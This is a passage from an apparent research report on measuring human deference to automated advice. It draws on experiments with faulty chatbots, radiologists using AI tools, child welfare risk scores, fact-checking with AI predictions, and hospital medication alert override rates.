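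The experiment compared groups and recorded no first answer for each problem, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often people abandoned a right answer. People working alone got 54% of the problems wrong, so some who followed the faulty chatbot would have been wrong anyway, perhaps with the same tempting answer. The 31% accuracy figure must include trials on which people never opened the chat, because anyone who followed wrong advice 80% of the time could have been right on at most 20% of the trials on which they consulted it.

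A group comparison can still give rough equivalents of the two relative measures. With the faulty chatbot, accuracy fell by 15 points from 46%, so people lost about a third of the answers they would have got right. This implies a relative self-reliance of about 0.67. With the correct chatbot, accuracy rose by 25 points out of a possible 54, so people corrected a little under half of their likely mistakes. This implies a relative AI reliance of about 0.46. Both are net changes and include trials without any chat. The two measures total 1.13, which suggests that people discriminated a little between good and bad advice but also deferred a good deal.

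It is harder to establish whether the participants followed the chatbot without scrutiny. Someone might have worked through its reasoning and found it convincing, since wrong reasoning looks right on problems of this kind. According to PsyPost, people who trusted technology more were more likely to surrender, which could reflect either careless acceptance or a decision to rely on a source they believed to be good.

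A later experiment tried to rule out sensible delegation by using a language model that was usually wrong on the questions. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, 27% of answers were right without AI and 9% with it. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% with AI. Paying people for good performance raised accuracy with the AI only to 16% and the share of "I don't know" answers only to 8%.

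The fall in "I don't know" answers is especially relevant to control because a person who admits ignorance has assessed the question and concluded that they can't answer it. The AI seems to have replaced that assessment in most cases. But using a bad model rules out sensible delegation as an explanation only if participants had reason to know that the model was bad. Someone used to reliable chatbots could reasonably have trusted this one.

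### Whether stating a first answer changes the result

People may defend an answer because they wrote it down. If so, they would show more independence in experiments that ask for a first answer than in settings where nobody asks for one.

In the first study of *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) asked 34 students to estimate the calories in foods. The students gave their own estimate for each food, saw five other people's estimates and answered again. Another 33 students saw six estimates but not the name of the food, so they could not form an opinion first. Students who had given their own estimate kept it in 52.5% of cases, while those without one adopted the first estimate on their list in only 12.3%. The students without their own estimate were also more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories compared with 76 for the others.

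This result alone doesn't show that stating a first answer distorts the use of advice, because the group that gave an estimate was also the only one that knew what the food was. A second study, with 89 different students, separated the two factors by naming the food for one group without asking for a first estimate. That group's average error was again 76 calories, compared with 66 for students who didn't know the food. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that knowing the food is enough to distort the use of advice, because people form private estimates and favor advice close to them.

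The second study weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. Equal average errors don't prove that people held on to unstated estimates as firmly as stated ones, and the comparison is between separate studies. The students also had little to do except think about one familiar food. A police officer who sees a risk score before opening a long file might never form a private estimate. Experiments that record a first answer may therefore overstate how much judgment such an officer retains, even if they accurately describe what happens when people form a view first.

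Researchers could test whether asking people for a first answer protects their judgment. They would ask a random half of participants for one and plant the same errors in the advice everyone receives. If those who weren't asked adopted the errors more often, the difference would show how much asking protects judgment.

### Cases in which the first answer matches the advice

In the invented example, the officer's first answer matched the program's in 24 of 40 reports, and those reports do not count toward the relative measures.

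Campagner and colleagues try to get some information from changes in confidence. They count a case as appropriate reliance if correct advice makes a person more confident in a right answer, or if a person becomes less confident in a wrong answer that the advice shares. But a radiologist who starts at the top of the confidence scale can't become more confident, so the case counts against the radiologist even when both the radiologist and the AI are right. This may help explain why the MRI study scored −0.59 on the paper's measure of appropriate influence, where 0 is the score expected by chance. A change in confidence also shows only that the advice had some effect, not whether the person would have kept the answer if the advice had been different.

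Random planting is a better way to learn about agreement. Suppose 100 officers read the same file and all give a first answer of "high". Researchers show a score of "high" to a random 50 and "low" to the rest, and 20 of those who see "low" switch to it. The officers who saw "high" were similar on average, so about 40% of them would probably have switched too if they had seen "low". Their agreement would still look like concurrence in the log. This estimate can't identify which officers would have switched.

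Planting more errors produces more disagreements to study, but it also changes the system people are responding to. People may become suspicious within minutes if the AI is wrong half the time, as both versions were in the disease-screening experiment. An error rate of one in 100 would be closer to that of some workplaces, but a participant would have to assess about 1,000 cases to encounter ten errors.

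### Errors without a known truth

Researchers can plant an error only if they know what would count as one. This is easy for a simulated engine fire or a logic problem, and possible for medical images with an established diagnosis. For the ECG study, a cardiologist chose the traces from an existing collection. Cases with a settled answer may be easier than cases on which specialists disagree, and a person's own judgment might matter most in the disputed cases.

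Many professional decisions can't be checked against a known correct answer. If no attack follows after an officer scores a report as "high" and the police protect the woman, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. In the hiring and lending experiment, even the standard of correctness was in dispute. The discriminatory AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% compared with 85%), so an overseer who rejected its advice on grounds of fairness could have made a defensible decision that was financially mistaken. Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is also harder to detect when people consult language models about life choices, creative work or ethics.

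Without a known truth, researchers can't calculate the relative measures, but they can still test some aspects of control. They can vary the advice at random and record how often people change their first answers to follow it. They can also plant an error that is wrong whether or not violence follows, such as a risk score copied from another person's file. An officer who notices that the score doesn't fit has compared it with the file, but one who misses the error may also have read the file, if the copied score happened to be plausible for both people.

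## Time, information search and recorded reasoning as evidence

An officer who confirms a wrong score may have read the file and missed the problem, or may never have opened it. The final answer is the same either way, so researchers can look for differences in the officer's response time, the documents opened, where the officer looked and the reasons given.

These traces have to separate concurrence from both kinds of deference, without reading the file and after reading it.

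| Trace | Concurrence | Deference without reading | Deference after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Long enough to read the file | Too short to read the file | Long enough to read the file |
| Evidence opened | Documents that could contradict the score | Few or none | Documents that could contradict the score |
| Eye movements | On the evidence and the score | Mostly on the score | On the evidence and the score |
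| Reasons | Facts in the file that support the score | The score itself, or general phrases | Facts against the score, then a reason to give way |

Time, search and eye movements can show that an officer made no assessment. They are much less useful for identifying an officer who read the file and then deferred to the score, because an officer who agrees with the score reads the file in the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know the officer's own conclusion, from either a first answer or stated reasons.

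### Decision time

Suppose an officer needs at least four minutes to read a file. If the officer didn't already know the case and confirms the score ten seconds after opening the file, the confirmation can't be based on reading it. A long decision time is weaker evidence of reading, since the officer may have spent the time on the telephone.

The point from which review time is measured also matters. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital for ten months and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists formed their own judgment before viewing an AI tool's result. In the lung and breast cancer departments, they moved on quickly when the tool agreed with them. They had already searched the images by then, so measuring only from when the result appeared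 would make their review look like rubber-stamping.

Fast decisions can also reflect easy cases. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, timed teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, as they decided whether to investigate reports of child maltreatment. The teams spent about 12 minutes on the average report, with times ranging from one to 40 minutes. The few reports that took less than five minutes were clear-cut. The families had no earlier contact with the authorities, and the allegations concerned only past behavior or fell well short of the threshold for action.

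On average, the teams spent about 10.4 of the 12 minutes on the family's history, the new report and a first discussion. Teams with access to a computed risk score looked at it only afterwards, so they could not have spent most of their time on it.

Caseload also affects speed. Lebovitz and colleagues observed breast radiologists who each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending under three minutes per case. A fixed minimum time would flag much of their work, including careful work by experienced people. It would be better to compare one person's times on similar cases with and without the system's output. If an officer takes six minutes when the score is hidden and one minute when it is visible, the score has probably replaced some of the reading, though it may also have helped the officer find the relevant page sooner.

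### Which evidence people open

A decision can't depend on the contents of a document the person never saw. Suppose the only record that a woman's former partner has moved abroad is in an interview transcript. An officer who confirms the score without opening the transcript or hearing about it elsewhere would have made the same decision whatever it contained. An auditor could list the documents that might show a score to be wrong and check whether the officer opened them before confirming it. This would give fairly firm evidence of what the officer did not consider, but an officer who opened a document may still not have considered it.

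Warren, Shklovski and colleagues recorded this kind of search in a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026). An AI system predicted whether each of eight claims was true, and 208 online participants chose between using the prediction and doing more research. Half the predictions were wrong. Participants could open the two documents the system had based each prediction on. Some also saw a written explanation, while others saw only the prediction and the system's stated certainty.

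Participants used 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the wrong ones. The stated certainty couldn't have helped them tell these apart, because the researchers made it high for half of each. Participants who saw no explanation could rely only on the documents and their own knowledge, and they separated correct from wrong predictions about as well as everyone else. This is good evidence that they were assessing the claims.

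Participants who open fewer documents are not necessarily deferring more to the predictions. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. But the groups followed wrong predictions at similar rates, and the explanations quoted or summarized relevant passages from the documents, so people who had one may have needed to open fewer.

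Opening a document doesn't guarantee that it affects the decision. Nearly everyone opened at least one document for every claim, but participants reported using the evidence in only 68% of their decisions. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess their credibility from superficial features such as the format, the language and especially the presence of statistics.

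People who trusted the AI more reported using the documents less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). Trust may lead people to check less, but participants rated their trust after the task, so those who checked may instead have found errors and lost trust. Warren and colleagues also report that people with more trust followed the AI more often overall, but that this correlation was negative within each of the three groups. These results are difficult to reconcile, since neither trust nor reliance differed between the groups.

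The amount of checking also depends on how the task is set up. In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers instead asked whether they would use the AI's prediction and set a five-minute limit. In earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, only 10–28% of people clicked on them. Someone who leaves a source unopened may be deferring to the system, or may have been put off by a slow link and would have checked the same text if it had been one click away.

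### Eye movements

Eye tracking can show whether a person looked at a document after opening it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) fitted 19 intensive care physicians with eye-tracking glasses in a simulated hospital room. The physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a paper chart. For each patient, they prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation with four explanations on a large screen, and then confirmed or changed their doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were dangerously high or low.

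The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, making an average of 962 fixations (pauses of the eye) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself, and they did not clearly look more at any of the explanations. They also rejected unsafe advice more often. This suggests that they had their own view and noticed that the advice conflicted with it. But the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, so a physician could have recognized some of them from general knowledge of safe doses, without considering the particular patient.

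Nagendran and colleagues calculated the weight of advice from physicians' doses before and after the AI's recommendation. They found no strong correlation between weight of advice and the number of gaze fixations, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. By contrast, in an experiment by Cao and Huang on a spatial reasoning task, which Nagendran and colleagues describe, people who spent more of their time looking at the AI's recommendation agreed with it more often. A physician might stare at a recommendation because it is persuasive or because it is alarming, so the same gaze pattern could suggest deference in one setting and suspicion in another.

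Looking at something also does not show that a person has taken it in. Nagendran and colleagues used blinking as a rough measure of concentration, since people tend to blink less when they concentrate. The physicians blinked about 12 times a minute while looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin and about 24 times while looking at the AI's output, so they may have studied the patient more closely than the advice. With 19 physicians, the study could also have missed real relationships, including a difference in attention to the explanations.

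Even so, eye tracking could record the order in which a person looks at the evidence and at the AI's answer, which logs cannot do when both are already on screen. In the third department that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, radiologists estimated the maturity of children's bones from an x-ray on one monitor, while the AI tool's estimate was already entered in the report on a second monitor. Radiologists had an independent first answer only if they did not look at the second monitor too soon.

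### Checking a divergent result or dismissing it

The departments behaved very differently when the tool disagreed with their radiologists. Lung radiologists zoomed in on the area the tool had marked, scrolled through neighboring images, adjusted the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist then accepted two of three marks that only the tool had made and rejected the third. Another rejected two marks as normal bone. Lebovitz and colleagues call this practice AI interrogation and report that the lung radiologists regularly updated their opinions as a result.

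Breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. In their experience, the tool flagged a lot of harmless tissue, and they had little time to investigate every mark. Both groups overrode the tool, but overrides in the lung department usually followed a fresh look at the image, while those in the breast department often did not.

The breast radiologists had already examined the whole image, and one explained that she could ignore a mark because she had seen the same mass on earlier scans. Like the radiologists in the MRI study by Campagner and colleagues, they seem to have kept their judgment and control of the diagnosis, but they had stopped assessing the tool.

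Lebovitz and colleagues describe work outside the lung department as unengaged, meaning that radiologists either regularly ignored the tool or accepted its result without much reflection. These two habits would produce override rates at opposite extremes, but an observer would see that in both cases the radiologist had stopped comparing the tool's result with the image.

### What caseworkers said about risk scores

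Speech can reveal what people concluded as well as what they examined. Eiermann and colleagues obtained verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, covering 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had recently introduced a program that used 460 variables from child welfare and public benefits records to score each child's risk of being removed from home by the authorities within two years. Scores ranged from 1 to 20, and the chance of removal was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The meetings were part of a randomized trial in which only some teams could see the score.

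The teams reviewed the family's history, read the new report and discussed whether to investigate it or screen it out (take no further action). Teams with access to the score opened it only after reaching an initial decision. The transcripts therefore include that decision as spoken, although nobody had to enter it in a form.

When the score supported their decision, caseworkers remarked briefly on it, saying for example that it "makes sense", and went on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance where a team questioned a score that agreed with it. Mid-range scores frustrated the caseworkers, who had to choose between two actions. One team that was unsure whether to investigate opened a score of 8 and found it no help, and a caseworker described a 12 as "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal at each score, which the teams could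 have used to set a cutoff, but nobody discussed it.

Scores that contradicted the team's decision led to the longest conversations. Caseworkers usually explained these scores away by arguing that the program gave too much weight to a family's past or to factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked information about the family's present circumstances. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another screened out a neglect report, also scored 19, after noting that the child did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

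Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In the first, a team had screened out an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, though the report could not rule out abuse. In the second, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable, and the team contacted the colleagues handling the open case to propose a joint investigation. Both teams gave reasons based on the details of the case, so they seem to have reconsidered it rather than simply followed the score.

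Only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see the score, so two changes in 207 understates how often the score changed those teams' decisions. But the transcripts are strong evidence that when these teams agreed with a score, they had mostly reached the same conclusion independently. They had already decided from the report, which the program could not access. A record with only a score of 18 and a decision to investigate would not show whether the team decided first or opened the score first and followed it.

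The override rate would have no clear meaning here, because the program gave a score but no recommendation. An auditor would need to choose a cutoff above which screening out a child counted as an override. With a cutoff of 10, screening out a child who scored 12 would be an override, although the caseworkers considered a score of 12 uninformative.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams investigated more often when scores were higher, and found no significant association. Widespread deference to the scores should have produced one. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out odds of investigation roughly three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1.

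### Agreement for different reasons

People can accept a system's conclusion and reject its reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* gives the example of a parent deciding whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. One AI advisor recommends declining because being present is a way of caring for them. A second recommends declining because it leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. If the parent declines for the children's sake, an acceptance rate would count this as agreement with both advisors, even though the parent shares only the first one's reason.

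An experimenter could separate these reasons by changing a fact that matters to only one of them. After learning that no bigger offer will come, a parent who had adopted the second advisor's reason might take the promotion, while one who wanted time with the children would still decline. If people's decisions follow their own reasons in such tests, their earlier agreement was probably concurrence.

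*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports an experiment on which of these advisors people prefer. The researchers measured the values of 121 participants with a questionnaire and built three advisors for each person from the results. The first recommended the option that the person's values favored and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons, and the third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option. After reading replies to eight dilemmas, participants chose the third advisor most often (40% of choices), followed by the first (31%) and the second (29%).

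Whether the advisor shared people's reasons therefore made no detectable difference when it recommended the option their values favored. This matters for oversight because people who don't mind why a system agrees with them may not notice when it is right by accident. But the experiment inferred the favored option from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. It also measured whom they would consult, not whether they followed the advice, so it cannot show how often people defer.

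For the same six tasks, participants refused every advisor in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them. Evidently, many people who welcomed advice wanted to keep the final decision.

### Composed reasons and the effect of being observed

Stated reasons are most informative when they contain something the person could not have taken from the system. If a program displays "previous threats" as its main factor and the officer writes the same thing on the form, the officer may have copied it. The officer could not have copied a reason based on an interview that the program never received. Even then, the officer may have decided to confirm the score before searching the interview for support.

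The child welfare transcripts contain reasons of this later kind. Teams criticized the program's methods only after its score had contradicted them, and accepted confirming scores without comment. Some of the criticism was also mistaken. One caseworker attributed a family's score to the parents' criminal record, which the program did not use. Such remarks show that caseworkers were defending their decisions, but provide little evidence that they had assessed the score. The evidence that they made the decisions themselves comes from their discussion before they saw the score.

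People's later accounts of what influenced them can be unreliable even when they have no decision to defend. Nagendran and colleagues asked the physicians how useful each type of explanation had been, and the physicians' ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. The ratings could still be accurate, since a physician might find an explanation useful after a short glance, particularly a simple chart, but neither measure can substitute for the other.

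Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking people to think aloud as they work. But according to Nagendran and colleagues, talking adds mental effort and can change how people approach the task. An officer who would have confirmed a score at a glance may start to look for reasons because someone is waiting to hear them. The caseworkers' conversations are better evidence in this respect because the caseworkers had to talk to each other anyway to reach a decision.

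The caseworkers knew about the cameras, and one remarked that the researchers were watching. Eiermann and colleagues considered self-censorship unlikely because the caseworkers chatted freely about their personal interests. This suggests that they spoke frankly, but it is weaker evidence that the cameras didn't affect how hard they worked. A team could joke on camera and still read each report more carefully because it was being recorded. If so, the recordings would overstate how much judgment teams exercise when nobody is watching.

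### Estimating reliance from unaided decisions

Few workplaces record conversations or eye movements. If a workplace also has no record of a person's answer before they saw the program's score, researchers can estimate reliance by modeling how the person decides without the program. They have the program score a random sample of files but hide those scores, then use the results to estimate how often the person would match the program unaided on files of different difficulty. If the person agrees with the program more often than that when its score is visible, this suggests that the score changed their answers.

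Suppose an officer working alone matches the program on 90% of clear files and 60% of ambiguous ones. With the score visible, the officer accepts 95% and 90%. The formula d = (A − q) / (1 − q) then gives

clear files: (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.50

ambiguous files: (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75

When the officer would otherwise disagree with the program, the officer goes along with it half the time on clear files and three quarters of the time on ambiguous ones. A more detailed model could vary these shares with the program's stated confidence or with the officer's accuracy on each type of case.

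The results depend on the model's assumptions that the officer works on the hidden-score files as they would if the program did not exist, and does not abandon answers that the program shares. Errors in classifying the files as clear or ambiguous would also distort the estimates. Because the model estimates rates, it can't show in which confirmations the officer gave way.

Decision times could make such a model more informative. If the officer spends as long on ambiguous files with the score as without it, the 0.75 may mean that the score resolved the officer's doubts or that the officer felt pressure to conform. If the officer takes six minutes without the score and ten seconds with it, the officer has probably stopped reading the files.

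## Overridden alerts in hospitals

Between June 2015 and December 2017, prescribing software at two hospitals in Riyadh displayed 4,446,730 alerts about medication orders. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Dismissing an alert can take as little thought as confirming a risk score, so this rate does not by itself show that the doctors exercised more independent judgment than a police officer who confirms 95% of risk scores.

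### From order to override

When a doctor at the Riyadh hospitals entered a medication order, software checked it against the patient's record and rules about allergies, doses, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions. If the order broke a rule, an alert appeared. The doctor could cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and leave the order as it was. Doctors who overrode an alert had to choose a reason from a menu and could then type an explanation. Other hospitals use passive alerts, which appear as text beside the order and need no response, and doing nothing counts as an override.

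The doctor enters an order before any alert appears, so the software has a record of the doctor's first answer, which most workplaces lack. Every alert is also a disagreement, because the software warns only when an order breaks a rule. The override rate for alerts is therefore roughly one minus the switch fraction, and is not comparable with the officer's override rate, which also counts agreements. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, counted 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. Even if doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, they went against the software in no more than about 10% of orders, so by the officer's measure they accepted at least 90% of its outputs.

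The person who sees an alert may not be the one who decided what to prescribe. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* describes an English hospital where prescribers overrode 69% of alerts. The senior doctors who made prescribing decisions on ward rounds were often unaware of the alerts, presumably because a junior colleague was at the computer.

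The logs contain little about why doctors override alerts. In Riyadh, 37.7% of overrides were logged as "no overridden reason selected" and another 43.3% as "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision either. Doctors typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those explanations were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh". Some overrides needed little explanation. Almost 80% of the alerts concerned duplicate drugs, and a doctor could trigger several by ordering 9 milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, as tablets of different strengths.

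### Who decides whether an override was appropriate

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In the 15 studies that reported whether overrides were appropriate, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate overall. This share also varied widely within each type of alert.

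| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Patient's old age | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Poor kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

These ranges are approximate. Elsewhere, Poly and colleagues give 84% as the upper limit for appropriate overrides of interaction alerts, and list a study in which reviewers approved only 12% of overrides of kidney alerts.

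A high override rate does not necessarily mean the overrides are poor. In one intensive care study in the review, doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and reviewers approved 87.5% of those overrides. In the outpatient study with the 12% approval rate, prescribers overrode 78% of kidney alerts.

The reviewers were usually pharmacists or doctors. They based their criteria on guidelines and earlier research, then checked whether the patient's chart supported the override. For example, if a prescriber had written that the patient tolerated the drug before, the reviewers could look for earlier prescriptions. Most studies that measured agreement between reviewers used kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Poly and colleagues report values from 0.79 to 0.97. Agreement this high shows that reviewers applied the criteria consistently,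 but they could still have missed facts that the doctor knew and never wrote down.

Reviewers agreed less in Seoul, where the alerts were passive and so doctors' reasons weren't recorded for reviewers to check. Kappa was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

Alsaidan and colleagues judged 79% of 307 overrides appropriate, but only 59% of the 92 in their pilot study. The larger sample included similar numbers of most alert types, so duplicate-drug alerts made up only 12% of it. The 79% therefore can't be applied to all 4.2 million overrides.

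Overrides judged inappropriate do seem to be less safe than those judged appropriate. In the intensive care study where doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, inappropriate overrides were associated with 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 across all the types of alert studied, compared with 2.7 per 100 for appropriate ones. But these judgments don't show whether a doctor considered the alert, since a doctor could make an appropriate override without reading it or an inappropriate one after thinking hard about it.

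### Kidney alerts and frequent overriders

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) is the source of the 29.4% at the bottom of the review's range. The study covered 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals. Software estimated each patient's kidney function from age, weight and a blood test. When a prescriber ordered certain drugs for a patient with poor kidney function, the software adjusted the suggested dose or frequency and offered a link to alternatives. Over three years, 584 prescribers triggered 4,120 of these alerts and overrode 3,221, or 78.2%.

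Cho and colleagues sampled 300 overrides by prescribers who had each triggered more than 20 alerts, of which 289 were usable. They first examined six months of kidney results, because a temporary dip or a value close to the threshold could justify the order. They then searched the record for evidence supporting the prescriber's stated reason and checked whether the patient had already tried a substitute. They judged only 85 of the 289 overrides (29.4%) appropriate, with high agreement between reviewers (kappa = 0.93).

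Most prescribers said they overrode the alert because the patient had tolerated the drug before, but reviewers approved only 58 of 180 such overrides. They approved 72 of 201 overrides for renewed prescriptions and two of 43 for new ones. With a renewal, the prescriber's first answer may be an old decision that nobody has reconsidered. Overriding the alert then keeps that decision in place without showing that anyone has reassessed the patient.

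Cho and colleagues also compared the 25 most frequent overriders with the other prescribers who had triggered more than 20 alerts. The last three rows below apply each sample's share of appropriate overrides to 100 alerts.

| | Most frequent overriders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 95.0% | 78.9% |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 28.4% | 31.6% |
| Appropriate overrides per 100 alerts | 27 | 25 |
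| Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts | 68 | 54 |
| Alerts heeded per 100 | 5 | 21 |

Prescribers who overrode more alerts do not seem to have been using better knowledge of their patients. The most frequent overriders made about 16 more overrides per 100 alerts, and reviewers would probably have rejected about 14 of those 16. More than two thirds of the most frequent overriders also often overrode alerts about allergies, interactions or older patients. This suggests a general habit of overriding, although these prescribers may also have received more irrelevant alerts of every kind.

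The pattern varied by drug. For metformin, a diabetes drug, reviewers approved 14 of 26 overrides by physicians who overrode less often, but only 11 of 53 by the most frequent overriders. For hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, reviewers approved a larger share of the frequent overriders' decisions, though that difference was not statistically significant. The metformin result could be due to chance, since several drugs were compared and the sample for each was small.

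### Accepted alerts that change nothing

A doctor can cancel a drug order when an alert appears and enter it again an hour later. A simple log would record the alert as accepted, even though the patient still gets the drug. Park and colleagues therefore counted an alert as overridden if the doctor left the order unchanged or placed the same order for the same patient again within 48 hours.

The researchers had deliberately selected 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted, which gives an override rate of 52.4%. When they read the medical records and applied this definition, the rate rose to 92.9%, or 355 of 382. At least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted must therefore have been overrides.

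An earlier study at the same hospital, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020), found an override rate of 61.9% using only logs. Park and colleagues attribute much of the difference between 61.9% and 92.9% to their definition. But they had also chosen 20 medication alerts that doctors overrode especially often, and the hospital had changed the database behind the alerts.

The 48-hour rule can count an alert as overridden even when the doctor took it seriously. A doctor might cancel an order, wait for a blood test, and order the drug again because the result was reassuring. The rule counts this as an override, just as it would if the doctor had cancelled the order to get rid of the warning and then re-entered it.

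Doctors may also accept a recommendation without signing the resulting order. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Accepting it put preselected orders into an electronic shopping cart, where the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors added an order for a blood test to the cart in 28.2% of the 1,243 alerts, but signed only about a third of those orders. The acceptance rate for the test was therefore either 28% or 9%, depending on whether acceptance means adding the order or signing it. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, which describes a trial of a machine-learning alert for opioid overdose risk, counts accepted but unsigned orders separately.

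Overriding an alert doesn't necessarily mean rejecting its advice. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts in Samal and colleagues' study and postponed another 14.6%. In 650 of the 742 overrides, doctors said they were overriding the alert because they planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Doctors took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.6% in a control group whose doctors never saw the alerts. The alerts therefore seem to have influenced some doctors who did not sign the orders offered in them.

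### Alert fatigue and alerts that deserve dismissal

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue in which a doctor becomes less responsive to a type of alert after repeated exposure. But researchers sometimes define it partly by the override rate, as *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) does, and then it is circular to say that fatigue causes a high override rate.

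In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible mechanisms of alert fatigue in records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. One was overload, in which people receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitization, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

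The results for clinical reminders, such as those about vaccines and cancer screening, supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients made no clear difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, whereas a decline would be expected if clinicians were becoming desensitized. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so a further fall would have been hard to detect.

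Another explanation for the results on repeated reminders is that a clinician who has already considered and rejected a reminder has good reason to dismiss it the next time. Many alerts are also irrelevant from the start. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital admission alert that appeared by accident when outpatient clinic staff opened a patient's record. Overriding such an alert shows neither fatigue nor careful judgment about the patient.

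The two explanations predict different responses to the few alerts that matter. Someone who reads alerts and rejects the bad ones should heed most of the good ones, while someone who dismisses alerts automatically will miss both. The Seoul figures allow a rough test:

| Reviewers' view of the alert | Alerts | Heeded | Overridden | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 28 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 354 | 8 | 340 | 6 |

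Reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have scored 92.7%, because 354 of the 382 alerts were irrelevant. Doctors heeded 46% of the relevant alerts and only 2% of the irrelevant ones, which is better evidence that they were paying attention. That difference may be exaggerated, because Park and colleagues defined relevance partly by whether the alert had helped the doctor. Doctors also failed to heed more than half of the relevant alerts, so some fatigue is possible too.

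Facts about the patient can also help explain overrides. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% of the rest, so they were clearly not dismissing every alert automatically. Previous use might have reassured them that the drug was safe, or they might have been renewing a prescription out of routine.

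A randomized experiment could test whether doctors dismiss alerts because of fatigue or for good reason. A hospital could turn off low-value alerts for a randomly chosen half of its doctors and compare how both halves respond to the same important alerts. If fatigue is the problem, the doctors who see fewer alerts should heed more of the important ones. Records of how long each alert stayed open, and whether the doctor looked at the relevant test result before dismissing it, would help show whether doctors in either group considered the alerts.

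### Machine-learning alerts

Most of these alerts follow fixed rules. Much less override data exists for alerts from machine-learning systems, even for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals often try to predict. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* (2026) reviews models for intensive care and finds that few studies tested them in real clinical work and that studies reported false alert rates inconsistently.

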